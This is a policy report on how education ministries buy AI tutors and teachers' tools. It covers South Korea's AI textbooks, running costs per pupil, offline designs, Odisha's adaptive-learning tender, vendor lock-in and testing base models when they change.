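Teachers have reason to worry about being monitored. In the Indian state of Assam, the government introduced an app that uses facial recognition to record the attendance of pupils and teachers. It reportedly curbed unauthorised leave and removed over 300,000 duplicate pupil records, but teachers complained that it failed in poor light and took up their time. Catching absent teachers is a legitimate aim, but teachers who have been monitored through one government app will probably be wary of the next one, even if it only plans lessons.

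### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea planned to make AI-powered digital textbooks compulsory from 2025, beginning with English, maths and computing. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports a budget of $760 million over three years to train all teachers in digital technology. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* puts the project's public cost at over 1.2 trillion won (£650 million), with another 800 billion won from publishers. The training budget was worth roughly 1.1 trillion won, so the two public figures may overlap. Adam and Lester's figure of $70 million is much lower and may cover only part of the programme.

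In January 2025, after opposition from teachers, parents and politicians, South Korea's education ministry let schools choose for a year whether to use AI textbooks. About 30 per cent were using them when lessons began in March. According to ministry data in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks*, 1,843 of 6,339 elementary schools used one for third-grade English. Scroll.in reports 37 per cent for the first semester, perhaps because it counts schools differently.

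In August lawmakers reclassified the books from official textbooks to supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* reported that schools would lose financial support for the subscriptions. Adoption then fell below 20 per cent, according to Privacy International.

Adam and Lester treat this as a lesson about teachers, and some evidence supports them. In one survey, 87.4 per cent of teachers felt unprepared, and many complained of extra work. The ministry aimed to finish the training in 2025, the year the books arrived, so many teachers probably received the product before they had learned to use it.

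Politics explains at least as much. President Yoon Suk Yeol had championed the textbooks, and parliament impeached him in December 2024 after he tried to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, had campaigned on rescinding the policy. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* reports that 98 per cent of schools in conservative Daegu used a textbook in at least one subject, against 8 per cent in more liberal Sejong. Training can hardly have differed that much between two cities in one national programme. The National Assembly had voted to downgrade the books by early January 2025, before any class had used them, so poor classroom results can't have prompted the vote.

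Haste and parents' worries made the project easier to attack. Lawmakers accused the ministry of rushing development without testing or safeguards, and parents' groups and teachers' unions went to court over privacy, screen time and the lack of consultation. Adoption later fell partly because schools had lost their subsidy. These reports don't show whether pupils learned more or less with the textbooks. Consulting teachers earlier would probably have won the project some defenders, but the project might still not have survived the change of president. A trial in a few hundred schools would at least have given the new government results to consider before it decided.

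### What to put in the tender

Teachers should help define the problem before the ministry writes its requirements. The Lesson Genie team assumed that most teachers taught one grade each, and discovered the mistake only by spending a month in schools. Later, teachers noticed that the tool was planning lessons from the wrong textbook pages because editions differed. The developers then added a way to confirm the page with a photograph. These cases show that teachers find faults that developers miss, though nobody has compared the tool's results with those of a tool designed without teachers.

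A panel of teachers should also score the bids, and it should include teachers from ordinary schools as well as enthusiasts. Each teacher could use the competing tools for two weeks with their own classes and textbooks. To check how well a tool matches the curriculum, the panel can pick 50 textbook pages at random, request a lesson plan on each, and count how many plans cover the right topic at the right level. A general chatbot may fail this test even if it writes attractive lessons, because they may fit another country's syllabus.

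The contract should pay for training, including the teachers' time, and for support after the first day. Training held on unpaid evenings will mostly reach teachers who were already keen. A ministry can test whether the training works by planting mistakes in lesson plans. For example, 40 trained teachers could each check ten plans, half of which contain one error, in the time they would normally have. If they catch 120 of the 200 errors, they miss 40 per cent. With a tool that gets 5 per cent of its plans wrong, about 2 per cent of all its plans would then reach pupils with a mistake. The true figure will be higher, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

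Teachers should be able to edit whatever an AI tool produces, so that they can correct it. Plans and worksheets should open in a common format that a teacher can change on a phone, and a marking tool should let the teacher overrule any mark. Tutors had to simplify some of Tutor CoPilot's suggestions, which were "too smart" for young children. Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* reports that about a fifth of the supervisors' edits in the first Eedi trial changed the tone or added something personal. But a supplier shouldn't be able to use the teacher's freedom to edit as a reason to make the teacher answerable for every error, because it could then sell a carelessly made product to people with no time to check it.

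The ministry should not use a teacher's logs to judge that teacher unless teachers or their union have agreed in writing. A teacher's questions show what the teacher doesn't know. The Rwandan teachers who practised their English with Tari would probably have stopped if an inspector could have read the conversations, and their pupils would have been worse off. Grouped data can still be very useful. Rising Academies saw in its records that teachers kept switching to Kinyarwanda, asked them why, and built a translation feature. The agreement should say who can see named records, how long the supplier keeps them, and which serious cases, such as a threat to a child, are exempt.

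Finally, a supplier that promises to save teachers time should have to measure how long the whole task takes, including checking and correcting, and compare that with teachers who don't have the tool. Pupils in both groups should sit the same test. The phased rollout described earlier suits teachers' tools because the lottery can assign whole schools and no pupil needs a device. If the tool saves an hour a week and scores hold steady, the ministry can decide whether that hour is worth the price. If scores fall, teachers may be using the tool's plans without having had time to read them.

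## What does an AI tutor cost to run, and can it work with poor connectivity?

An AI tutor that a company gives away can still cost a ministry more than ten dollars per pupil a year, because the company doesn't pay for tablets, internet connections or the people who keep them working. In the example below, the total is about $18 per pupil if classes share tablets and about $61 if they don't. The base model accounts for less than $2 of either figure.

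### What belongs in the budget

The recent World Bank working paper *Costing AI Use in Education in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* covers how ministries should budget for AI. A blog post introducing it, *Budgeting for AI in education*, describes three overlapping ways of paying for educational technology. Ministries first bought devices and software outright, then subscribed to services, and now also pay for each use of a language model. A ministry that pays in all three ways has equipment that becomes outdated, flat subscriptions that cost the same when nobody logs in, and usage charges that can be unpredictable.

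Budgets have often covered the visible upfront purchases and left out the larger running costs. Prado de Almeida, Gamberini Coz and colleagues (2026) try to correct this for Latin America and the Caribbean in *Digital Learning Cost Calculator*. Their calculator, made for the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 48 months and includes connections, licences, trainers and support staff. But it has no line for electricity, repairs or metered use of a language model, so a ministry buying an AI tutor would have to add them.

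### A yearly bill for one school

Take a school with 320 pupils in eight classes of 40. Each class uses the tutor in two of its 30 weekly lessons, with two pupils sharing each tablet, as in Sierra Leone. The example uses the calculator's prices for Nicaragua, many of which are averages for Central America. A tablet costs $278, an ordinary internet plan costs $31 a month, and a learning platform costs $3 per pupil a year. A teacher earns $247 a month.

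The cost of the base model depends on how much pupils write. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google and Fab AI counted about 130 messages per pupil in nine weeks, including Gemini's replies. At that rate, a 36-week school year would bring about 260 replies per pupil. Suppose the model reads 4,000 tokens before each reply, because it needs the instructions and the earlier conversation, and then writes 500. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the yearly cost per pupil is:

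260 × (4,000 × $1 + 500 × $5) ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.69

| Item | When the ministry pays | Classes share 20 tablets | School has 160 tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, lasting four years | At the start | $4.34 | $34.75 |
| Repairs and losses | Every year | $1.74 | $13.90 |
| Wi-Fi and backup power | At the start | $0.43 | $0.58 |
| Internet plan | Every year | $1.16 | $1.16 |
| Base model | Every year | $1.69 | $1.69 |
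| Tutor licence | Every year | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Teacher training | Every year | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| Technical support | Every year | $3.09 | $3.09 |
| Content, course design and evaluation | Mostly every year | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Total per pupil a year** | | **$17.88** | **$60.60** |

The estimate assumes that repairs and losses cost a tenth of the tablets' price each year. It also assumes that four teachers attend a course every year and that one support worker on a teacher's pay looks after three schools, which is the calculator's ratio for rural areas. The last item assumes $320,000 a year for a programme of 500 such schools. Mains electricity for charging would add only a few cents, but a school without it would need solar panels and batteries.

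The two totals differ because the eight classes together need tablets for only 16 lessons a week. They can share one set of 20 if the timetable keeps those lessons apart, although shared tablets may wear out sooner. With 160 tablets, buying and repairing them accounts for 80 per cent of the total cost.

Even if the supplier charged nothing for the licence or the base model, the shared version would cost about $13 per pupil and the other version about $56. An official who receives a free offer should therefore ask who will pay the remaining costs.

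### When the bill changes

| Change | Shared tablets | 160 tablets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 | $61 |
| Tablets last two years instead of four | $22 | $95 |
| Satellite connection at $194 a month | $24 | $67 |
| A full-time support worker in the school | $24 | $67 |
| Base model costs ten times as much | $33 | $76 |

An internet connection is a fixed cost for a school, so small schools pay more per pupil. Satellite internet costs about $7 per pupil in this school but $29 in a school with 80 pupils, and the schools that need it are often small. The full-time support worker matters because the Sierra Leone trial had one in every school.

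If the base model cost ten times as much, it would be the largest expense with shared tablets, but 160 tablets would still cost more than the model. The model's cost could rise that much with a more capable model, with pupils using the tutor at home every evening, or with a language that takes several times as many tokens as English. Sharing tablets also keeps down the model's cost, which would double if each pupil had a tablet and wrote as much as a pair does now.

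An AI tutor is harder to justify where teachers' pay is low, unless there are no qualified teachers to hire. The shared version costs the school about $5,700 a year, enough to employ nearly two more teachers at Nicaraguan pay. In Honduras, a teacher earns $1,068 a month according to the calculator. Higher support and training costs there would raise the tutor's cost to about $30 per pupil, but the school's total would be only about three quarters of one teacher's annual salary.

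All these figures are rough. Prado de Almeida and colleagues add a margin of 25 per cent either way, which is the typical spread in the prices they collected. Ministries in Africa or Asia should replace those prices with local ones.

### Three ways to reach weakly connected schools

A text-based tutor needs little data. If each message used 50 kilobytes, including the app's own traffic, all 320 pupils together would use about 8 GB a year. A connection that fails halfway through a lesson is a harder problem, and there are three main ways to work around it.

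An AI tutor can run through messaging on ordinary phones, as Rori does on WhatsApp. WhatsApp still needs an internet connection, so some schools would have to use plain text messages or voice calls. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* includes both in what it calls "small AI", low-cost tools for places with little electricity or internet access.

Text messages are poorly suited to long explanations. One message holds 160 characters, so a 200-word reply takes about eight. At one cent per message, a year of conversation at the Sierra Leone rate would cost about $23 per pupil, more than the whole shared-tablet programme costs per pupil. The tutor would have to keep its replies very short, and it couldn't show a diagram of a fraction. The supplier's server would still record every exchange, but on a family phone the records wouldn't show which child was typing.

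**Content stored on the device.** The tablet or a school server stores exercises, explanations and hints, and uploads pupils' results when a connection returns. The Commonwealth of Learning recommends this design. Pupils can't get answers to questions the developers didn't foresee. Still, adaptive exercises in Andhra Pradesh produced a larger gain than any of the AI tutor trials described earlier, so losing the conversation may matter less than it seems. Delayed monitoring is a bigger problem, since a message about abuse could sit unread on a tablet for a week. The offline version should therefore name a local person pupils can contact.

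**Small models on local machines** can hold a conversation without the internet, but they have done badly in recent tests. They did much worse in Kiswahili than in English, and they often gave away answers when simulated pupils kept pressing for them. One of them became far more accurate after extra training and being given correct solutions, but none of these tests took place in a classroom.

The Commonwealth of Learning would use local models for basic quizzes, translation and finding facts in approved material, and send complex mathematical reasoning to a larger model in the cloud. But a mathematics tutor needs that reasoning constantly, and the template forbids sending pupils' own words to an outside cloud by default. Under that default, the weaker local model would have to answer pupils' questions. Logs would also stay in the school until the next connection, and a machine that missed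 updates would keep running an old safety filter.

| Design | Main loss in teaching | Main loss in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Diagrams and longer explanations | Unclear which child is writing |
| Stored content | Answers to unexpected questions | Reports and alerts arrive late |
| Small local model | Accuracy, especially outside English | Late alerts and outdated filters |

For most schools with poor connectivity, the best starting point seems to be stored exercises with checked solutions, plus the full tutor whenever the connection works. A small model could then handle narrow tasks, such as choosing which stored hint fits a pupil's mistake. Satellite service at $194 a month comes to about $9,300 over four years, so a local server that costs less than that may also save money if somebody nearby can maintain it.

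### Was the Nigerian programme a bargain?

The strongest value-for-money claim is about the World Bank's after-school programme in Nigeria. AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* (2025) reports that the programme produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of schooling for every $100 spent. The newsletter equates the pupils' gain with 1.5 to 2 years of school, which implies that the six-week programme cost roughly $47 to $63 per pupil.

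Turning this into a benefit-cost ratio requires a money value for a year of schooling. Suppose each year of schooling adds $100 to a person's annual wages for 40 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, which gives later income less weight, those extra wages are worth about $1,700 when the person starts work. The 3.2 years would then be worth about $5,500, or 55 times the $100 spent.

This ratio assumes that a test-score gain after six weeks raises wages as much as finishing extra years of school, and that the gain lasts. Nobody has measured whether it lasted. If pupils kept a quarter of the gain, the ratio would fall to 14. If half of that remaining gain came from the extra class time, the ratio for the chatbot alone would be about 7. The cost could also be higher where schools lack computer labs, which the Nigerian schools already had.

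A return of seven times the cost would still be excellent. But the same method gives large ratios for almost any cheap programme that raises scores, so a ministry can't use the ratio alone to decide whether to buy a tutor or something else.

### Other uses for the same money

Two non-digital programmes compete with AI tutors for the same budget. Structured lesson plans give teachers daily guides, matching materials for pupils and regular coaching. Teaching by level means grouping children for part of the day by what they can do instead of by age. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, a group of researchers that advises governments on education spending, rated both among its "great buys" in 2023.

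If a lesson-plan programme costs $10 per pupil a year and raises scores by 0.10 SD, an AI tutor on shared tablets would have to raise them by about 0.18 SD to give the same gain per dollar. The Sierra Leone result would meet that threshold if a full year of use achieved at least as much as nine weeks did, but the Tennessee result would fall short. With 160 tablets, the tutor would have to raise scores by 0.61 SD, well above what any of the AI tutor trials found.

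Teaching by level also helps the pupils who are furthest behind, while the tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria helped stronger pupils most. A ministry needn't choose only one approach, because the lessons in Sierra Leone followed a fixed structure. In a phased rollout, it could give some schools the lesson plans alone and others the plans with the tutor, and see whether the tablets add enough to justify their price.

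The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education* argues that ministries should compare the cost of AI with the cost of expanding ordinary teaching. In sub-Saharan Africa, meeting international education goals by 2030 would require an extra $6.4 billion a year for primary teachers and $38.7 billion for secondary teachers. The comparison is fair for a tutor that replaces some teaching, but in Sierra Leone the teacher was still in the room, so the school system had to pay for the tutor as well as the teacher's salary.

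The World Bank would have ministries give teachers AI tools first, then add pupils in selected grades, subjects or regions, and finally build AI into assessment and administration, according to *世界银行倡导分阶段部署人工智能教育应用* (2026), a summary of the costing paper in the Chinese newspaper 中国教育报. The first phase is certainly cheaper. OpenEduCat, which sells school software, uses $15 per teacher a month as an example price. For the four mathematics teachers in the example school, that comes to $2.25 per pupil a year. It is less clear whether the first phase is also better value, since trials of teachers' tools have not yet established a lasting gain in learning.

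### What bidders should price and demonstrate

A tender should require every bidder to state the full cost over the whole contract on the same itemised form. The form should include what the ministry will pay to others, such as for tablets, connections and support staff, because a tutor with a cheap licence may need newer tablets. EdTech Hub found that chatbot prices depend on the number of queries, the complexity of the features and whether the chatbot mixes languages within a reply. Officials should therefore specify all three and ask for prices at perhaps 100, 500 and 2,000 messages per pupil a year.

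Ministries should also cap usage charges. In a programme of 160,000 pupils, the base model in the example would cost about $270,000 a year, but $2.7 million if pupils wrote ten times as much. A flat licence avoids that risk but wastes money when few pupils use the tutor. If only 5 per cent do, a licence priced at $3 per pupil costs $60 per actual user. Paying by use, up to a yearly maximum, protects the ministry in both cases. The contract must specify what happens near the maximum, or the supplier could quietly switch to a weaker model or cut pupils off just before their exams. A sensible rule is that the supplier warns the ministry at 80 per cent of the maximum and keeps the service unchanged while the two sides decide what to do.

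Each leading bidder should run its tutor for three weeks in a few ordinary schools that the ministry chooses. A full class should log in at the same time, using the school's own connection and the tablets the ministry plans to buy. The supplier can train the teachers, but its staff should stay away during lessons. Officials would count how many scheduled lessons took place, how long pupils waited for replies and how often somebody had to call for help. On one day, they should switch off the internet without warning the supplier and see what the pupils can still do.

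## How can a ministry avoid depending on one vendor?

An AI tutor that is cheap in its first contract can become expensive in its second if the ministry can't easily leave the supplier. This is vendor dependence, a situation in which changing supplier would cost so much that the buyer must accept the supplier's terms. Suppose a ministry pays $3 per pupil a year for 160,000 pupils, and moving to an equally good rival would cost $960,000 in retraining, new lesson plans and transferred records. Spread over a three-year contract, that comes to:

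$960,000 ÷ (160,000 × 3) = $2 per pupil a year

The supplier can therefore raise its price to almost $5 before the ministry would save money by switching suppliers. If the ministry halves the cost of switching, it also halves the price increase the supplier can impose, even if the ministry never switches.

### How dependence builds up

A supplier adjusts its tutor's instructions until one particular base model replies well, which makes the tutor dependent on that model. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, as the tests of answer leakage showed. The supplier may therefore be reluctant to switch, leaving the ministry dependent on the same AI company's model.

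A ministry becomes dependent on a supplier when its teachers write exercises and correct explanations in the supplier's editing software, because it may have no practical way to move that material even if it owns all of it. Pupil records can also be hard to move. A new supplier can use a list of each pupil's answers if it knows what every exercise tested, but the old supplier's estimate of what the pupil knows usually makes sense only in the old software. Without usable records, every pupil has to start again with a placement test.

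Retraining teachers may be the most expensive part of changing vendors. In the Bogotá trial, support for teachers cost far more than licences, and a ministry that changes products has to repeat much of that work. Schools also usually manage tablets with software that controls which apps can run. If the supplier holds the administrator password, the ministry may be unable to install a rival product on tablets it owns.

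A free offer creates all of these ties before anyone discusses a price. When the free period ends, the company can charge as much as a rival would plus the cost of moving, which is $5 in the example above. The ministry should therefore get a renewal price in writing before it trains any teachers.

### When the supplier fails

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, agreed in 2023 to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million for Ed, a chatbot that would advise pupils and parents. The district launched Ed in March 2024. In June AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched off the chatbot after paying about $3 million. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that summer. In November federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and customers.

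If the charges are true, professional investors missed the problem, so a procurement committee reading the same accounts would probably have missed it too. Los Angeles at least had not paid in full in advance. Parts of Ed that displayed information from other systems also stayed online because they didn't need the chatbot.

Byju's, an Indian education company, was far larger, valued at $22 billion in 2022. That year it agreed to give its lessons free to pupils in Andhra Pradesh's government schools, and the state bought about half a million tablets to carry them. In July 2024 a tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against Byju's parent company over a debt of about 1.6 billion rupees (roughly US$19 million) to India's cricket board. In 2025 its main learning app disappeared from Google's app store, reportedly because the company hadn't paid its cloud provider.

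A ministry can't avoid this risk just by choosing a big firm or a free product. The product's design affects how much schools lose if the supplier stops supporting it. Lessons stored on a tablet still work after the supplier closes, although nobody corrects them or updates them for a new syllabus. A chatbot that runs on the supplier's servers stops working when they are shut down.

### Withdrawn models and political pressure

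Even a financially sound supplier can lose the AI model its tutor runs on. AI companies regularly retire old models, usually giving the firms that rent them some months' notice. Users of the companies' own apps may get no notice. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT overnight, then brought the older model back for paying users after they complained. An unannounced change to a model is harder to deal with than a withdrawal because lessons continue and teachers may not connect a rise in bad replies with the update.

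Governments can also interrupt a service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A school system is a much less likely target than an oil refiner, but the case shows that a customer can lose service because of a foreign law even if it has paid its bills. Storing data inside the country protects the records but does not guarantee access to a model that a foreign company controls.

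Domestic politics can keep a product in schools or remove it. If a president has promised a product to every school, as El Salvador's has, a minister may keep it even if it works poorly. South Korea's AI textbooks lost their official status after a change of government. A contract can't remove this risk, but it can set a date on which the ministry must publish results and decide whether to continue, and an agreed payment if the ministry stops for reasons other than those results.

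### Odisha's tender for 762 schools

The Indian state of Odisha included unusually detailed terms on ownership and exit in a 2026 tender for personalised adaptive learning (PAL) software. The Odisha School Education Programme Authority (OSEPA), which ran the purchase, published its replies to bidders as *Response to queries raised in the pre-bid meeting on 07.04.2026* (2026). The software was to teach mathematics and science in grades 6 to 10 at 762 schools. The winner would also supply 9,048 tablets to 754 of those schools, as the other eight already had enough devices.

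The software has to work without the internet, even though the state says every school is connected. The program and lessons are stored on a memory card in each tablet. When offline, the program still chooses exercises based on the answers stored on the tablet, and it sends the results to a central server when the connection returns. Suppliers should normally update the software online, but must send new cards to schools where that doesn't work. Pupils can also log in from their own phones at home, but only online.

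Lessons must be in Odia, the state's main language, and the supplier must use a secure commercial cloud service hosted in India and include its cost in the licence price. The software's maker also needs a report from EdTech Tulna, the Indian quality review described earlier. The state added this requirement in April after a bidder suggested it. But a report on any one subject is enough, so a company could qualify with a review of its mathematics lessons even if nobody had reviewed its science lessons.

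Odisha pays only for active licences. According to OSEPA's *Response to queries raised in the pre-bid meeting on 14.07.2026* (2026), a licence counts as active if a pupil's login records at least 20 minutes of learning a week and three sessions a month, for at least four weeks in a quarter. A licence could therefore qualify with as little as 80 minutes of learning in three months, the same amount of time that pupils in Andhra Pradesh's PAL programme spend in one week.

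The definition is also weak because Odisha licenses devices, with no limit on how many pupils use each one, but measures activity by pupils' logins. The average school in the April tender had about 49 licences and 400 pupils. If one active pupil is enough to make a licence payable, the supplier could collect the full fee when only 12 per cent of pupils use the software. A ministry that copies the clause should specify the share of pupils who must be active.

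After the third year, the licence becomes perpetual and free of royalties within Odisha. The supplier keeps whatever it owned before the contract, and the state owns what the supplier makes specifically for the project. When the contract ends, the supplier must provide six more months of free support to help with the handover.

These terms give Odisha more protection than most buyers have. Because the program runs from a memory card, the state could in principle keep using it for years without the supplier. A perpetual licence for an AI tutor would be worth much less, because it would cover the tutoring layer but not the base model that the supplier rents, and the tutor couldn't reply without that model.

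### What the bidders objected to

| Odisha's requirement | Bidders' objection |
|---|---|
| One firm supplies tablets, software and field staff | Specialists can't compete; allow two firms to bid together |
| Licence becomes perpetual after year three | Drop it, or clarify whether it includes the source code |
| Security updates continue after the contract | No end date and no price |
| Six months of free exit support | Unclear whether it applies if the state ends the contract early |
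| Payment by active licence | Use depends on electricity, exams and teachers |
| State can add schools at the same unit price | No limit on the number, even if tablets become dearer |
| Tulna report needed to bid | Takes three to four months; accept a promise instead |

The state answered every objection in the table by saying that the clauses were "self-explanatory". It gave the same answer to more than half of the 76 queries in the April document. Elsewhere in the document, it answered the ownership question more clearly, telling bidders that their existing software would remain theirs. But bidders still couldn't tell whether "all deliverables become the Client's property" covered any source code written for Odisha.

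A ministry is often right not to soften a clause, because bidders naturally ask for easier terms, but refusing to explain a clause can cost the state money. A firm that doesn't know how long it must provide security updates will either add a large margin to its price or not bid, and the firms that don't bid may be the careful ones. Bidders also complained that nearly a third of the first year's licence fee depended on "satisfactory performance", with no way to measure it, and that the department's own top official would settle disputes.

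Odisha relaxed some of its tender rules. In April it had asked bidders for a past project worth at least 300 million rupees (about US$3.4 million), or two or three smaller ones. When it reissued the tender in July for more schools, it halved those amounts and lowered the experience required of the software's maker from 1,000 government schools to 500.

Other changes seem to have come from bidders trying to exclude each other. In April a bidder objected that few education firms hold CMMI Level 3, a certificate for well-documented software processes, and the state agreed to accept other certificates. In July another bidder asked the state to make CMMI compulsory. In the next round, described in OSEPA's *Response to queries raised in the pre-bid meeting on 24.07.2026* (2026), others asked it to remove the requirement again, and it declined. Bidders also said that only one manufacturer's tablets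 met the specification, partly because the tablets had to accept a one-terabyte memory card, although the project needed only about 50 gigabytes. The state referred them to a correction.

The single-supplier rule may also provide less accountability than it appears to. A bidder can offer another company's software if it has that company's written authorisation. ITI Limited, a state-owned firm seeking a partner for the Odisha bid, passes requirements such as the Tulna report on to the partner's software in its *Corrigendum-II* (2026). Odisha could then have a contract with the bidder but not with the firm that understands the code. It should at least require the software's maker to sign the ownership and exit clauses.

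### The missing rules for an AI assistant

In April, bidders made two suggestions that would have brought Odisha closer to buying an AI tutor. One was an AI "doubt solver" that would answer pupils' questions with hints and step-by-step explanations in Odia and English. The other was an AI companion that would motivate pupils and remind them to revise. The state replied that the clauses were self-explanatory, which doesn't settle whether a bidder may include either one.

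The clause on helping pupils, as the bidders quoted it, calls for the software to "offer immediate assistance through hints, solutions, explanations and explanatory videos". Another calls for it to guide pupils who keep guessing. An adaptive program with stored hints can meet these clauses safely enough because reviewers can read the hints in advance. But a chatbot that gave every pupil the full answer at once would also meet the first clause. None of the three sets of answers specifies when a solution may appear, how accurate an explanation must be or who would test it.

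The state was more precise about usage, confirming that the software should log a pupil out after 15 inactive minutes and that playing a video does not count as activity. A pupil who watches a 20-minute video without touching the screen would therefore be logged out before it ends, and the bidder worried that the lost minutes would reduce its payment. The state told bidders to find a fair way to track use.

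### Separate contracts and second suppliers

Haryana bought tablets and software separately. A ministry buying an AI tutor can go further by opening its own account with the AI company or cloud provider and having the supplier's tutoring software use that account. The ministry would see the real cost of the base model and could keep the account when it replaced the supplier. But it would also have to pay the usage-based charges and protect the account from misuse.

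Each extra contract creates another place for faults. Suppose four firms separately provide the tablets, the connection, the tutoring layer and the base model, and each part works 99.5 per cent of the time, the level Odisha requires of its software. If faults occur independently, all four work together 98 per cent of the time:

0.995⁴ ≈ 0.98

In a school year of 1,080 hours, the tutor is unavailable for about 21 hours instead of five, even though every firm has met its contract. Somebody in the ministry then has to find out which part failed while four firms blame one another.

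Joint bids are a reasonable compromise. A bidder in Odisha proposed letting a tablet firm and a software firm bid together, with one in the lead and both liable for the whole contract. The state could still have dealt with one firm, while having a direct claim on the software's maker. Odisha refused the proposal, which is hard to understand unless it feared that the two partners would disagree.

A ministry can also divide its schools among several suppliers. In the July round, a bidder asked Odisha to use at least two and pointed out that Haryana had divided its software among three. *Implementing Personalised Adaptive Learning at Schools* (2018), a draft guide for states from India's Ministry of Human Resource Development, had already proposed letting promising new suppliers in each year while existing ones kept their original schools for several years. The guide's reasons were that good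 firms won't invest in a product without some long-term security, and that pupils need at least eight to twelve months with the software before results show.

Using different vendors in different schools keeps a second firm ready, with approved lessons and local staff, to take over if the first fails. The ministry has to pay for two training programmes and two sets of curriculum content, and may lose a volume discount. Teachers who move between schools may also have to learn another product. The backup is probably worth these drawbacks in a system of 1,500 schools, but probably not in one of 40.

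### Getting content and records out

The Commonwealth of Learning advises ministries to require software that can export and import approved lesson plans, test questions and marking guides. It also advises labelling each approved item with its version, origin and licence. The licence matters because a supplier may have mixed its own exercises with the ministry's, or used pictures that it has no right to pass on. If nobody has recorded who owns what, the next supplier may be afraid to use any of the material.

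A useful export of pupil records lists each answer with the date, the exercise and the curriculum topic it tested, in a plain format that any database can read. It should also include conversation logs, teachers' corrections and the results of the ministry's own tests. An export containing only a PDF of each pupil's progress report would be almost useless to a new supplier.

Suppliers usually agree to hand over these files when the contract ends, which is too late if their staff have already left. The ministry should receive a copy every month and store it on a system it controls. Once a year, it can give one school's files, with names removed, to a local university and ask it to rebuild the pupils' histories. If the university can't do it, a new supplier couldn't either, and the ministry can withhold part of the next payment until the current supplier provides usable files.

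Monthly copies cost little to store, but they put children's data on a second system. A ministry that can't secure that system should keep answers and test results but leave out the conversations, which are the most sensitive part and the least useful to a new supplier. Memory cards carry a similar risk. Odisha required encryption on them, then dropped the requirement. A bidder warned that anybody could remove a card and copy its contents, but the state didn't restore the rule.

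### A ban on training with pupils' data

Stopping a supplier from training its models on pupils' work protects competition as well as privacy, which is the usual reason for doing so. If only one firm can learn from local pupils' conversations with its tutor, it will probably have the best product in the next tender.

A complete ban on training with pupils' data would also prevent developers from using a tutor's mistakes to improve it, which matters most in languages with little written material. The 2018 Indian guide suggested giving developers combined data from the programme through a national platform while letting each supplier keep its algorithm secret. A ministry could apply this idea by banning private use of the data and allowing training only on a cleaned collection that it owns and offers to every qualified firm. Obtaining parents' consent and carefully removing personal details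 would still have to come first, and both would need funding.

The ban on training models with pupils' conversations has to bind the AI company behind the tutor as well as the vendor, since pupils' messages pass through the AI company's servers. A ministry can ask both firms for a written promise, short storage periods and the right to an audit. Compliance is still hard to check, because inspecting a finished model doesn't reliably show whether it was trained on pupils' conversations.

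### Notice and re-testing when the model changes

The contract could require 60 days' notice of a new base model, with both versions running during that time, and give the ministry the right to refuse the new version if it fails testing. Testing takes most of the effort. The full test described earlier, which checks whether the tutor withholds answers, takes two teachers about 50 hours each, so four model changes a year would take about 400 hours, not counting checks of accuracy or a second language. A ministry could keep the full test for new base models and test only about 100 conversations when the supplier just rewrites the model's instructions.

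Officials can catch unannounced changes by sending the tutor the same 50 secret questions every week. Replies will vary a little even if the tutor hasn't changed, and 50 questions are too few to detect a small decline. But a sudden jump from giving away one answer to giving away ten would show that the tutor has changed.

The right to refuse a new model is of little use if the AI company is about to withdraw the old one. The supplier should therefore show that its tutor also works with another company's base model, and that this version passes the ministry's tests. This roughly doubles the initial testing, and it may raise the price because the supplier has to maintain two sets of instructions. But it is the most direct protection against a withdrawn model or a political dispute with one country.

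### Can test scores decide who gets the contract?

The ministry's tests could also make suppliers replaceable. A ministry might approve two or three firms, test their tutors each year and assign new schools to the firm whose tutor performs best. This would be one way to try the benchmark-based contracts that the Center for Global Development has raised as a possibility.

A ministry shouldn't disrupt lessons by moving schools to another tutor over a small difference in test results. If one tutor handles 90 per cent of 300 conversations well and another handles 87 per cent of a different 300, the margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Testing both tutors on the same problems would narrow that margin. Even then, the ministry should move schools only if their current tutor fails the pass mark or a rival leads by enough to justify retraining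 the teachers.

The Center for Global Development also considers the opposite approach, rewarding firms for building the capacity to keep improving. Governments shouldn't have to wait for the next tender to get a better model, but even suppliers can't predict what they will be able to offer in two years. A contract could therefore require the supplier to keep the tutor's test results above the pass mark and to offer better base models as they appear, at a price both sides can check.

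### Open-weight models and code held in trust

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. Once a ministry has a copy, the developer can't change that copy or switch it off. Commercial subscriptions expose ministries to interruptions, unstable prices and foreign jurisdiction, so the Commonwealth of Learning prefers locally hosted models for routine work. It suggests a pilot could start with one server at a ministry or public university and software with no licence fee.

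A national service would need much more. At the usage rate in Sierra Leone, 160,000 pupils would need about 42 million replies a year. Spread evenly over 1,080 school hours, that is 11 replies a second, and mid-morning peaks could be several times higher. The ministry would have to buy enough machines for the peak, and they would sit idle for nearly 90 per cent of the year unless universities or other departments could use them. In the earlier cost example, renting the base model for the same number of pupils cost about $270,000 a year. To run its own model for the same money, the ministry would have to cover engineers' salaries as well as the machines.

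Those engineers would look after servers, replace old models and maintain the store of approved lessons. The Commonwealth of Learning acknowledges that this takes different skills from buying a subscription, and that ministries may stall while they look for a perfect system. It suggests that ministries work with universities or that small states share services. It also accepts that local models may not match the strongest commercial ones on every open-ended task, which is a serious limitation for a tutor that has to handle whatever a child types.

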